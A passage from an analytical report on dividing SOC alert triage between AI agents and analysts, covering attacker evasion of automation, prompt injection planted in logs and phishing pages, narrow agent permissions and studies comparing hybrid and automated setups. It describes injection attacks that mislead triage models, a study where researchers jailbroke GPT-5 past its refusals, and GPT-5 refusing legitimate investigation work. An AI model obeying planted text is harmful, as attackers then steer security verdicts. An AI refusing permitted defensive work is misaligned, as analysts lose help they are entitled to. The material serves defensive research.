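| Floods analysts with alerts | A sudden rise in similar, low-value alerts and in overdue cases | Grouping related alerts, and analyst time reserved for important systems |
| Keeps activity looking routine | Attacks in the random sample of closed alerts, or many closed alerts around one account | Random review, and confirmation from independent data |
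| Provokes containment of legitimate users | A wave of containments with no other evidence of a break-in | Limits per hour, and protected accounts |
| Plants text that misleads a language model | Log entries or emails that address an AI, or a verdict that contradicts the records | Screening of the text, and narrow permissions for the agent |

### Flooding analysts with alerts

An attacker who cannot avoid raising an alert may try to hide it among others. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, modelled this for the control room of an industrial plant, where an attacker mixes real attacks with feints meant only to raise alerts. In the simplest version of the model, each new alert makes the operator drop the one she is inspecting. Their remedy, also called RADAMS, makes up to three of the following alerts less noticeable so that she can finish her inspection.

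If alerts arrive at random at rate β and an inspection takes time d, the chance that no more than m new alerts interrupt it is

e^(−βd) × (1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!).

Suppose an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average and an inspection takes 15 seconds, so βd is 1.5. An operator who reacts to every alert finishes only 22% of inspections. If RADAMS holds back three alerts, she finishes 93%. But if the attacker sends alerts four times as fast, she finishes only 15% even with three held back.

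In the simulation, RADAMS reduced the expected loss by up to 20%. Under the standard settings, holding back three alerts worked best for every kind of alert, but three was the maximum allowed, so a higher number might have worked better. The benefit disappeared when feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks and made up more than 80% of events. At the model's prices, $270 a day would pay for about 24,000 events in that mix, or one every 3.6 seconds. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, heavy flooding no longer benefited the attacker, because each feint used too much of the attacker's budget.

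No real operators took part, and most SOCs queue alerts instead of interrupting analysts with each one. The 20% may therefore not carry over, but the effort feints take probably still matters. A SOC can make extra feints useless by grouping them. If 5,000 failed sign-ins from one source form a single case, the next one adds no work. But a real attack could go unnoticed in the group, so the software should reopen the case when something different happens, such as a successful sign-in.

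A threshold that rises with the length of the queue is especially easy to exploit, because a flood of alerts would cause the software to close some that it normally escalates. The team should cap how far that threshold can rise. It should also reserve some analyst time for its most important systems, even though this makes other cases wait longer. Finally, it should limit the default action for overdue cases, because a flood could otherwise make hundreds of laptop cases overdue and cause the software to isolate those laptops automatically.

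### Activity that looks routine

Automatic closure works because harmless activity is repetitive, so an attacker can benefit from imitating it. Turcotte and colleagues consider this a low risk for AACT, the system that closes alerts at Sophos. They argue that, because AACT learns from analysts' verdicts, an attacker would have to keep imitating harmless activity until analysts labelled the imitation harmless. They think a sophisticated attacker would more likely try to avoid raising an alert at all.

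This argument is persuasive for alert types that analysts still see often, because an analyst then sees every attempt to mislead AACT. AACT also uses verdicts from other customers, which an intruder in one company can hardly influence.

The argument is much weaker once AACT closes nearly all alerts of a type. If analysts have already correctly dismissed hundreds of harmless alerts of that type, an attacker doesn't have to mislead anyone. Analysts would also be slow to notice that the type had become dangerous. If they see a random 1% of these alerts and an intruder causes five a day, it will take 20 days on average before an analyst sees one of the intruder's alerts.

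One correct verdict from an analyst would quickly raise AACT's scores for later alerts about the same account. But there is a risk until that verdict arrives, and the analyst may get it wrong, as happened with both events that AACT missed.

Random review shortens the wait, and an attacker cannot plan around it because nobody can predict which alerts it will include. If analysts review a share r of closed alerts, the chance that they see at least one of an intruder's k closed alerts is 1 − (1 − r)^k. The last column assumes 840 closures a day and 15 minutes per review.

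| Share reviewed | Intruder causes 5 alerts | 20 alerts | 100 alerts | Analyst time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% | About 4 hours |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% | 21 hours |

Few teams would have enough analyst time to use 10% for everything, but they could use it for administrators' accounts and important servers. A team could also suspend automatic closure for any alert type on which analysts have given too few verdicts in the past month. Sophos had 2,246 common alert types in its six-month dataset, so a minimum of 30 verdicts for each would require about 67,000 a month, or a third of all alerts. Analysts would give some of those verdicts anyway, but a minimum for every type would still add a lot of work.

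Checking alerts against independent data makes it harder for attackers to imitate legitimate activity. A source is independent if the attacker would have to break into another system to falsify it. In the Utrecht case, the intruder could have altered records on the infected laptop, but the sign-in service and the mail server kept their own records. Software could also check that the IT department had scheduled maintenance work before closing an alert as maintenance.

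An attacker who prevents a system from recording activity can also benefit if software treats missing evidence as reassuring. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, which searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one. Four found fewer records before closing. The researchers' own design, which requires stronger evidence for closure, made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

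That design processes about 37,000 tokens (word fragments) per alert, compared with 6,700 for a version with a single reasoning agent. In a test on 300 alerts, both versions caught 92.6% of attacks, and the extra agents only reduced false alarms. A SOC might therefore get much of the protection from the single-agent version, though neither was tested against an attacker who tampered with the evidence.

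Independent checks also create work when a source is unavailable or inconclusive. If this happened for 5% of 840 daily closures, analysts would receive 42 more cases, which would take over ten hours.

### Provoked containment

Automatic containment lets anyone who can imitate an attack disrupt the business. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists this among an attacker's likely goals and warns that at an industrial site a mistaken response could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller. In an office, if a playbook disables an account after enough failed sign-ins, anyone who knows the username can lock its owner out.

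The playbook should require evidence that an outsider cannot produce. An outsider can easily generate failed sign-ins, but a successful sign-in followed by a new forwarding rule requires access to the account. When the evidence is weak, the playbook can block the unfamiliar device but not the employee's own laptop.

A limit on containments per hour reduces the damage when an attacker provokes needless containments, but it can be costly in a real attack. Suppose a playbook may isolate 20 laptops an hour without an analyst's approval. If each needless isolation costs $200, the attacker can cause $4,000 in losses before an analyst looks at the case. But if ransomware hits 60 laptops, 40 of them have to wait, and at $20,000 each the delay could cost $800,000.

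The limit on automated actions should depend on the evidence. It can be low for signals that an outsider can produce and much higher when a program on a laptop is encrypting files. Separate limits also prevent an attacker from using up all the allowed actions with decoys. Koutidis and colleagues' system limits the number of actions per cycle and makes each rule wait before acting on the same target again. The wait prevents repeated disruption, but it could also delay the response to an intruder who returns.

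A few accounts need protection from automatic disabling, such as the emergency administrator account and the one that runs the payroll. The analysts' own accounts need it too, because an attacker who locked them out would disable the response to everything else. Intruders also want these accounts, so a full exemption would be dangerous. The playbook can instead end the account's sessions, require a new sign-in with a physical security key and call someone who can decide what else to do. This requires someone to be on call at all hours.

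### Planted text in logs and emails

A language model that triages alerts reads text that attackers wrote. Sign-in services record whatever username someone typed, web servers record the address a visitor requested, and mail filters pass on whole messages. An attacker can plant text there that the model treats as an instruction, or as a trustworthy statement that the activity is harmless. Researchers call this prompt injection. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that in a SOC, the log entry that records the attack can also contain the planted text, so the attacker doesn't need a separate way to deliver it.

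The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and synthetic logs. Planted text of several kinds succeeded 26.6% of the time across three tasks without defences, and 11.8% with the strongest ones. Some kinds never worked, while others succeeded in most cases without defences. Summaries were more vulnerable than verdicts. A misled summary rarely called the attack harmless but often omitted it or played it down, so a check for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. Escalating a case doesn't solve this if the analyst reads only the summary.

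GPT-5, a more capable model, did better in a related task. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) planted text in phishing pages and asked models to judge them. GPT-5's failure rate fell from 39.9% with simple instructions to 0.3% with defences that marked the page's content as untrusted, compared the page's address with an independent list of the brand's genuine addresses, and rejected answers in the wrong format. On real phishing pages with planted text, the rate fell from 52% to 8.9%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so current failure rates may be lower.

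These defences added about three seconds per page, and someone has to keep the list of addresses up to date. Weaker models also produced more false alarms. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, wrongly flagged 25.2% of legitimate websites with the defences, up from 6.5% with simple instructions. Koide and colleagues counted refusals and unusable answers as failures, because these also stop an automated process. A SOC should escalate such cases and never let an error close an alert.

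Detecting planted text is strong evidence of an attack, since ordinary users have little reason to address an AI in a username. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks such text and raises a high-severity alert that includes the source address. In a test with 20 planted texts, fixed rules caught 3 and a language model caught 18. With so few examples, the model's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

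Koutidis and colleagues ran a larger test, with 200 planted texts and 1,000 harmless log lines. Screening by a language model raised detection from 25% to 94.5% and blocked only one harmless line. The median processing time rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is fast enough for one computer to handle about 6,000 alerts a day. A quicker filter caught only 58%. However, the planted texts came from general collections of harmful requests to chatbots, so the 94.5% is weak evidence of how well screening detects text that merely claims an activity is authorised.

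### Narrow permissions for the triage agent

Since screening will miss some planted text, the damage depends on what a misled agent is allowed to do. Koutidis and colleagues' agent can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Ordinary software then writes the command and checks that the target has the right format.

In a live test with three simulated attacks, the agent proposed 41 actions, 36 of them correct. All 41 required approval, and none ran. When the attack involved a stolen account, the agent proposed blocking the attacker's address four times but never proposed disabling the account. Blocking was on the approved list, but the attacker could have continued from another address. A format check also cannot distinguish an attacker's address from the payroll server's, so the rules on protected systems must apply to the agent too.

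Permission to close alerts needs the same care, even though closing one changes nothing on any machine. An agent that reads text from attackers could be allowed to escalate any alert, but to close one only when a fixed check confirms the harmless explanation. Pandey and Bhujang advise requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support a harmless verdict, and treating its output on severe alerts only as advice.

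The agent should also be unable to change detection rules, exclusions or its own instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), GPT-4o mini missed under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first, but 97% when they emphasised efficiency. A SOC that tells its agent to clear the queue quickly could create a similar weakness even without an attacker, so changes to the instructions need the same review as changes to detection rules.

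Narrow permissions slow the response and leave less of it automated. Koutidis and colleagues' agent took 19 to 58 seconds to propose an action, not counting any time for approval. That is too slow for the fastest attacks, so a SOC should keep a separate playbook for clear cases such as ransomware. The playbook can isolate a laptop immediately, without a language model reading any text.

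## Whether hybrids outperform full automation and full human handling

A security operations center that divides alerts between software and analysts has to set thresholds, write handovers and audit the alerts the software closed. It could avoid much of this work by letting either analysts or software decide every case, so the hybrid is worthwhile only if it does better than both.

### A fair test

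A fair test would give the same cases to analysts alone, software alone and a hybrid of the two, and measure missed attacks, false containments, time to containment and analyst hours for each. Omitting any of these measures would favour one arrangement. For example, software that isolates every suspicious laptop would score very well if the test ignored false containments.

The testers would have to stage or replay the attacks. In live work, once one arrangement has isolated a laptop, nobody can see what the intruder would have done under the other two. Testers who stage the attacks also know which alerts are real without relying on the analysts or software they are testing. They can also run as many attacks as the test needs. If one arrangement misses 3% of attacks and another misses 10%, a test needs about 190 attacks under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a base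 rate of 0.01%, a SOC would have to wait for 1.9 million alerts to collect that many.

Each arrangement also needs its own randomly assigned analysts, because people solve a case faster the second time they see it. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* recommends such randomised comparisons for companies in general, partly because companies tend to overestimate their existing systems.

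Deciding how many analysts the human-only arrangement should get is harder. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 alerts a day take 250 analyst-hours, while two desks staffed around the clock provide 48. A test with the full 250 hours would measure how well people judge alerts, while one with 48 would measure what an ordinary SOC could achieve, with most alerts going unread. The two versions could easily favour different arrangements, so a good test would report both.

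### Why the best hybrid should cost least

A hybrid whose thresholds minimize expected cost cannot have a higher expected cost than full automation or full human handling, because both are settings of the hybrid. Full human handling is the setting where the cost rule's lower threshold is 0 and its upper threshold is 1, so analysts receive everything. Full automation is any setting where the two thresholds are equal, so analysts receive nothing.

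Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive. Of these, 900 each have a 0.01% chance of being an attack, 90 each have a 5% chance and 10 each have a 90% chance. Under the cost rule, a missed attack costs $50,000, a false containment costs $2,000 and a review costs $25. Analysts miss 10% of the attacks they review and wrongly contain 5% of the harmless alerts.

| | Missed attacks | False containments | Analyst hours | Expected cost |
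|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.1 | 86.5 | 0 | $177,500 |
| Analysts alone | 1.4 | 49.3 | 250 | $191,600 |
| Hybrid | 0.5 | 5.3 | 22.5 | $39,800 |

Without analysts, the software contains all 100 alerts in the two riskier groups, most of which are harmless. The hybrid closes the 900 least risky alerts, escalates the 90 in the middle group to analysts, and contains the 10 riskiest. It misses slightly more attacks than software alone but avoids nearly all of the false containments.

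The guarantee holds only if the estimates are right and the analysts perform as expected. The hybrid becomes more expensive than analysts alone if the true risk of the 900 alerts the software closes reaches about 0.38%, or 38 times the estimate. Ordinary drift is unlikely to cause so large an error (for comparison, CrowdStrike's error rate rose almost fivefold in a week), but an attacker who had learned to imitate one type of harmless alert might cause one.

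When analysts are overloaded, the hybrid can do worse than software alone, because a review that starts after the attacker has finished adds cost without preventing any harm. In the example, the hybrid loses its advantage over full automation if about two-thirds of reviews come too late. That share is high, but a team with little spare time could reach it in an unusually busy week.

Over-reliance does even more damage. An alert with a 5% chance of being an attack is probably harmless, so the software suggests that verdict. If analysts accept it without checking, they miss all 4.5 attacks expected among the 90 alerts, and the hybrid costs about $234,000. Software alone would have contained those machines, because it would have compared costs rather than chosen the likelier verdict.

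The calculation also omits the cost of running a hybrid. Auditing 60 closed alerts a day adds $1,500 at these prices, which is small compared with the savings. But a company with 20 alerts a day could have one analyst read them all in five hours, and probably doesn't need thresholds.

### Evidence from medicine

The same argument appears in a more general form in work by Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They divide the cases into a set S for software and a set T for people, and minimise

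Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k) over T.

Here g(x) is the software's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) is the human error after k units of effort, such as k doctors looking at the same scan. The total effort cannot exceed a fixed budget. Full automation puts every case in S, and full human handling puts every case in T. Unlike the cost rule, this version lets people spend the time saved by automating some cases on the cases they still handle.

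Raghu and colleagues tested dividing work between doctors and software on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the software on 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error to roughly 3.5%. Although the software was better on average, doctors were more reliable on about 5% of the images. The software also made no errors on the 44% of images that its triage ranked safest, so several doctors could examine each difficult one.

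This study is one of the few to compare all three arrangements on the same cases, though it simulated them using grades that doctors had already given. The researchers also tried many ways of dividing the images and measured each on the same test set, so the best result probably overstates performance a little. Sorting the images by the true error rates would have done much better, which suggests that a SOC could gain more from predicting whether the analyst or the classifier will be wrong on a given case than from a slightly more accurate classifier.

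Breast cancer screening provides evidence from live use. In a trial with 31,301 women, software classed low-risk scans as normal with no radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists also read every scan in the usual way for comparison. The hybrid reduced their workload by 63.6%, according to France's Institut national du cancer. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women. Closing scans unread cannot find extra cancers, so that gain must have come from the AI support on the others. The trial did not test AI alone, but another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times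 as many. The larger MASAI trial did not test automatic closure, because its software only decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. These results support closing easy cases unread, but the figures don't apply directly to a SOC. Tumours do not adapt to the threshold, a scan can wait for days, and about 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, while real attacks can be as rare as 1 alert in 10,000. A missed cancer is also usually discovered later, while a SOC may never learn of a data theft it missed.

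### When people and AI work on the same case

The best-known evidence against combining people with AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

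The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, combining them brought a gain of 0.46. Where the AI was better, it brought a loss of 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

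Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to distrust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

These results do not contradict the argument about thresholds, because most of the experiments tested assistance rather than a division of work. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Nobody had set a rule for which cases the AI should settle, so each participant had to work one out while answering.

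Only three of the experiments, with four results between them, gave people and AI separate parts of the job. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could easily be due to chance. In one of the three, physical therapists corrected the evidence that an AI then used to assess patients, and in another, people edited summaries an AI had written, so neither tested escalation.

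The exception is a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, in which an AI classified images and also estimated how well a person would do on each. It kept the images where its own predicted accuracy was higher and passed the rest to people. This hybrid was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The result is good for learned deferral, but it comes from one experiment on images, with no queue and no attacker. The meta-analysis therefore gives strong reason not to ask analysts to approve everything a better system proposes, but it is very weak evidence for or against escalation.

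The experiments may also have made people look like worse partners than they could be. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed them in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first released in December 2025. They point out that a typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and wasn't told which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 underlying papers included conditions with this feedback. Combinations did somewhat better in those conditions, at 0.12 compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

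The pattern was stronger where the AI explained its answers. The combination lost 0.31 with explanations but no feedback and gained 0.30 with both, though the second estimate is uncertain and based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust. That is plausible, but no experiment in the collection varied only feedback, so the difference may come from the tasks.

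Analysts are more like the participants who received no feedback, since they may close hundreds of alerts and never learn that one was an attack. The audit of closed alerts and the replayed attacks that a SOC uses for practice could provide some of the missing feedback if somebody tells the analysts the results. Telling them takes almost no effort, so there is good reason to do it without waiting for a better experiment.

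### Tests of AI alone

Whether analysts should approve an AI's verdicts depends on which of them judges incidents more accurately, and recent tests suggest that it is no longer safe to assume the analyst does. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated incidents in cloud accounts. These were attacks and harmless look-alikes, staged using 129 patterns from real incident records. The agent recognised 461 of the 475 attacks (97.1%) and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. However, the results for separate categories imply that it rejected only about 69% of false alarms, and the paper does not explain the difference.

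Begimher and colleagues give ranges for experienced tier 2 analysts: 85–90% of attacks recognised and 70–80% of false alarms rejected. At those rates, analysts would have missed between 48 and 71 of the attacks, while the agent missed 14. But the ranges come from operational data, and no analyst worked on the 794 cases. The real incidents behind the ranges may have been harder, and the analysts who handled them were short of time. It is plausible that the agent detects more attacks than an analyst does, but this comparison is far from a fair test.

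The agent was weakest on malicious files, where it rejected fewer than half of the false alarms. A better model would not have helped much, because the cloud logs the agent could search do not record what a program does inside a machine. The agent also found only about 42% of the evidence that engineers expected a thorough investigation to add, or about 34% when averaged across categories. A correct verdict may be enough to close or contain a case even with this much evidence missing, but an analyst who has to repair the damage would need more.

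About 60% of the simulated cases were attacks, far more than in a real queue. If the agent had the same accuracy on 10,000 alerts of which 100 were attacks, it would call about 7,270 harmless, including 3 attacks (about 0.04%). It would flag the other 2,730, including 97 attacks (3.6%). With fallible analysts, the cost rule is to close an alert if the chance of an attack is below 0.28% and to contain it without asking an analyst if the chance is above 27%. The agent should therefore close the alerts it calls harmless and escalate those it flags.

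| | Missed attacks | False containments | Analyst hours | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contains everything it flags | 3 | 2,633 | 0 | $5.4 million |
| Analysts handle everything | 10 | 495 | 2,500 | $1.7 million |
| Agent closes, analysts review what it flags | 13 | 132 | 683 | $1.0 million |

The hybrid is cheapest, but it misses the most attacks, because some get past the agent and others past the analysts. A SOC that would lose much more than $50,000 per missed attack might reasonably prefer one of the other arrangements. The table's figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that analysts are as accurate on the cases the agent flags as on the rest.

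Other models have scored higher on simpler alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models recorded network traffic and asked whether the alert that traffic had triggered was real. On 100 alerts from one public collection, half of them attacks, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. On 35 alerts from another collection, they scored 97.1% and 88.6%. The second collection included only five attacks, and each model missed one.

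The same models did less well on full investigations. The researchers took 25 scenarios from training sites for analysts, with 229 questions such as which file the attacker had downloaded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering an average of 82% of the questions in each scenario, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. When a model failed to find a malicious file, for example, it also failed every later question about that file. The questions also gave the models some guidance, whereas an analyst has to work out what to ask.

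GPT-5 also refused some of the work as a violation of its usage policy. Jajodia and colleagues got around the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. No SOC should depend on jailbreaks, so an agent that refuses a case halfway through should escalate it. The tests included no analysts, and both companies have since released stronger models. Models had already been improving quickly, as the older GPT-4o answered 58% of the questions and completed 3 scenarios.

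### What stronger models change

As a model improves, fewer cases are worth escalating to analysts. The agent that catches 97% of attacks rejects 73.4% of false alarms. If it rejected about 97.4%, more than 27% of the alerts it flagged would be attacks, in a queue where 1% of alerts are real. Containing every flagged alert automatically would then cost less than sending them to fallible analysts, so no hybrid would beat full automation.

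That figure depends on the base rate. If only 0.01% of alerts were attacks, the agent would have to reject about 99.97% of false alarms before it should act alone on everything it flagged. Better analysts would raise the requirement further, because their reviews would be worth more.

Published tests are too small to show whether a model has reached this level. GPT-5 rejected all 80 false alarms in the two collections, but by the rule used for auditing closed alerts, its true error rate could be as high as 3/80, or nearly 4%. That is above the 2.6% allowed at a base rate of 1%. To show that a model meets the 2.6% limit, a team would need it to classify about 115 false alarms without a mistake. At a base rate of 0.01%, the team would need about 11,500. Shadow mode can provide that many from the SOC's own alerts in a few weeks.

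Stronger models also weaken the case for having an analyst approve every action. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that if the software is more accurate than the analyst, requiring her approval will make the outcome worse on average. Letting the software act alone on cases it handles well would often be better.

Escalating some cases to analysts can still be worthwhile when software is better on average, as the eye scans showed. An analyst can be more reliable on a given case because she has information the software lacks, such as what the employee in Utrecht told her on the phone. The cases left for people may increasingly be those that depend on such information or require someone to accept responsibility for stopping a production line.

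A limit on containments per hour and a random audit of closures remain worth the small burden they add, however accurate the model becomes, because a single model repeats the same mistake in every similar case. For some alert types, the rest of the escalated work could shrink to almost nothing within a few years, and a SOC should let that happen if its own measurements support it.

### Assistance in working SOCs

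Studies of AI in live security work do not settle whether hybrids perform better, even though they involve real analysts and real incidents. The largest, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. The three Microsoft researchers compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, the company's language-model assistant, with 88 similar ones that had not, using data on 95,522 incidents over six months in 2024.

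In the third month after adoption, analysts with Copilot took 30% less time to resolve an incident, a saving of about 17 minutes from adopters' earlier average of 58. The effect was not significant in the first two months, perhaps because teams needed time to learn the tool. The third-month result was only just significant, and in one of the alternative analyses it was not significant. Bono and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may have bought Copilot while hiring more analysts, which would have shortened the times anyway.

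Even if the whole 30% came from Copilot, that would be weak evidence about how to divide the work. The measured time began when an analyst first opened an incident, so it left out the wait in the queue, where automatic closure should help most. It ended when the analyst marked the incident as resolved, so wrongly dismissing an attack in five minutes counted as a success. The main analysis also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours.

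In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe a much smaller study at the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues later tried their assistant with other analysts. Two researchers each handled eight real tickets both by hand and with the assistant. The paper reports a time saving of about 40%, though the published times give a saving of 36%.

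The assisted attempt at a ticket took 56% less time than the manual one when the researchers worked by hand first, but only 4% less when they used the assistant first. Much of the saving therefore came from having seen the ticket before. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. These took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, a saving of 37%. That is close to the headline figure, but it compares two different sets of four tickets, and the people who timed the attempts had built the tool.

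One ticket shows why an analyst was useful. The alert reported a possible attack on a web server's database using a function called REVERSE. The assistant found that other security services had flagged the source address, called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to check the traffic, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. Under full automation, the SOC might have taken a working web server off the network over a harmless image request. A fixed rule that always checks the traffic could also have prevented this, so the case supports gathering better evidence as much as it supports human review.

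Neither study tested escalation, because an analyst decided every case, with or without the AI. Neither tested the AI's verdicts without analyst review either, so it is unknown whether the analysts improved on them or made them worse. The time saved helps a team with a long queue, since cutting a review from 15 minutes to 10 lets the same people handle 50% more cases. But reviews would be shorter whether analysts handled every case or only escalated ones, so the saving doesn't show which arrangement is better.

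### What each study leaves untested

Security studies with working analysts rarely let the AI decide alone, and those that test the AI alone rarely give analysts the same cases. The table groups the main studies by which arrangement is missing, and it counts an arrangement as tested only if the study measured its results on the same kind of case.

| Study | What it compared | People who took part | Extreme left untested |
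|---|---|---|---|
| Kersten and colleagues, 2023 | Triage with and without a written procedure | 10 tier 1 analysts | Full automation |
| Kersten and colleagues, 2025 | Investigations with and without an evidence panel | 9 interns | Full automation |
| Moosmann and colleagues | Analysts' verdicts with the correct ones | 12 analysts | Full automation |
| Mohsin and colleagues, CyberAlly | Exercises using an assistant with unexplained earlier figures | 10 defenders in each exercise | Full automation |
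| Bono and colleagues | Resolution times with and without Copilot | Analysts at 177 organisations | Full automation |
| Banstola and colleagues, workshop paper | Eight tickets by hand and with an assistant | 2 researchers | Full automation |
| Turcotte and colleagues, AACT | Automatic closures with analysts' verdicts | Analysts at Sophos | Full automation |
| Screening trial reported by Allegretto | Closing low-risk scans with double reading of every scan | Radiologists | Full automation |
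| Microsoft, attack disruption | Nothing; one published case of automatic isolation | None | Full human handling |
| Huynh and colleagues | Fixed response rules with and without a language model | None | Full human handling |
| Khanna and colleagues | Models' labels with analysts' earlier ones | None during the test | Full human handling |
| Freitas and Gharib | Recommended verdicts with analysts' earlier ones | None during the offline test | Full human handling |
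| Tsegai and colleagues | Six designs of AI agent | None | Full human handling |
| Begimher and colleagues | One agent with estimates for analysts on other cases | None on the same cases | Full human handling |
| Jajodia and colleagues | 11 language models | None | Full human handling |
| Jalalvand and colleagues, L2DHF | Classifiers alone, fixed deferral and learned deferral | 1 simulated analyst who made no mistakes | Full human handling |
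| *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral* | A hybrid's error rates with its error budgets | None | Full human handling |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | Calculated results for different amounts of review | None | Full human handling, since analysts see only flagged alerts |
| Banstola and colleagues, main study | An assistant's verdicts with those of analysts who had seen them | Analysts at a university SOC | Both |
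| Elastic | Agents' verdicts with those of analysts who could see them | Elastic's own analysts | Both |
| Rajhans | Four ways of displaying an AI's advice | 12 analysts and 12 students | Both |
| Raghu and colleagues | Doctors, software and a hybrid on eye scans | None; the study reused doctors' recorded grades | Neither |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People, AI and the two together in 106 experiments | Mostly participants outside security | Neither, but only one experiment resembled escalation |
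| Berger and colleagues | The same experiments with and without feedback | The same participants | Neither, with the same limit |
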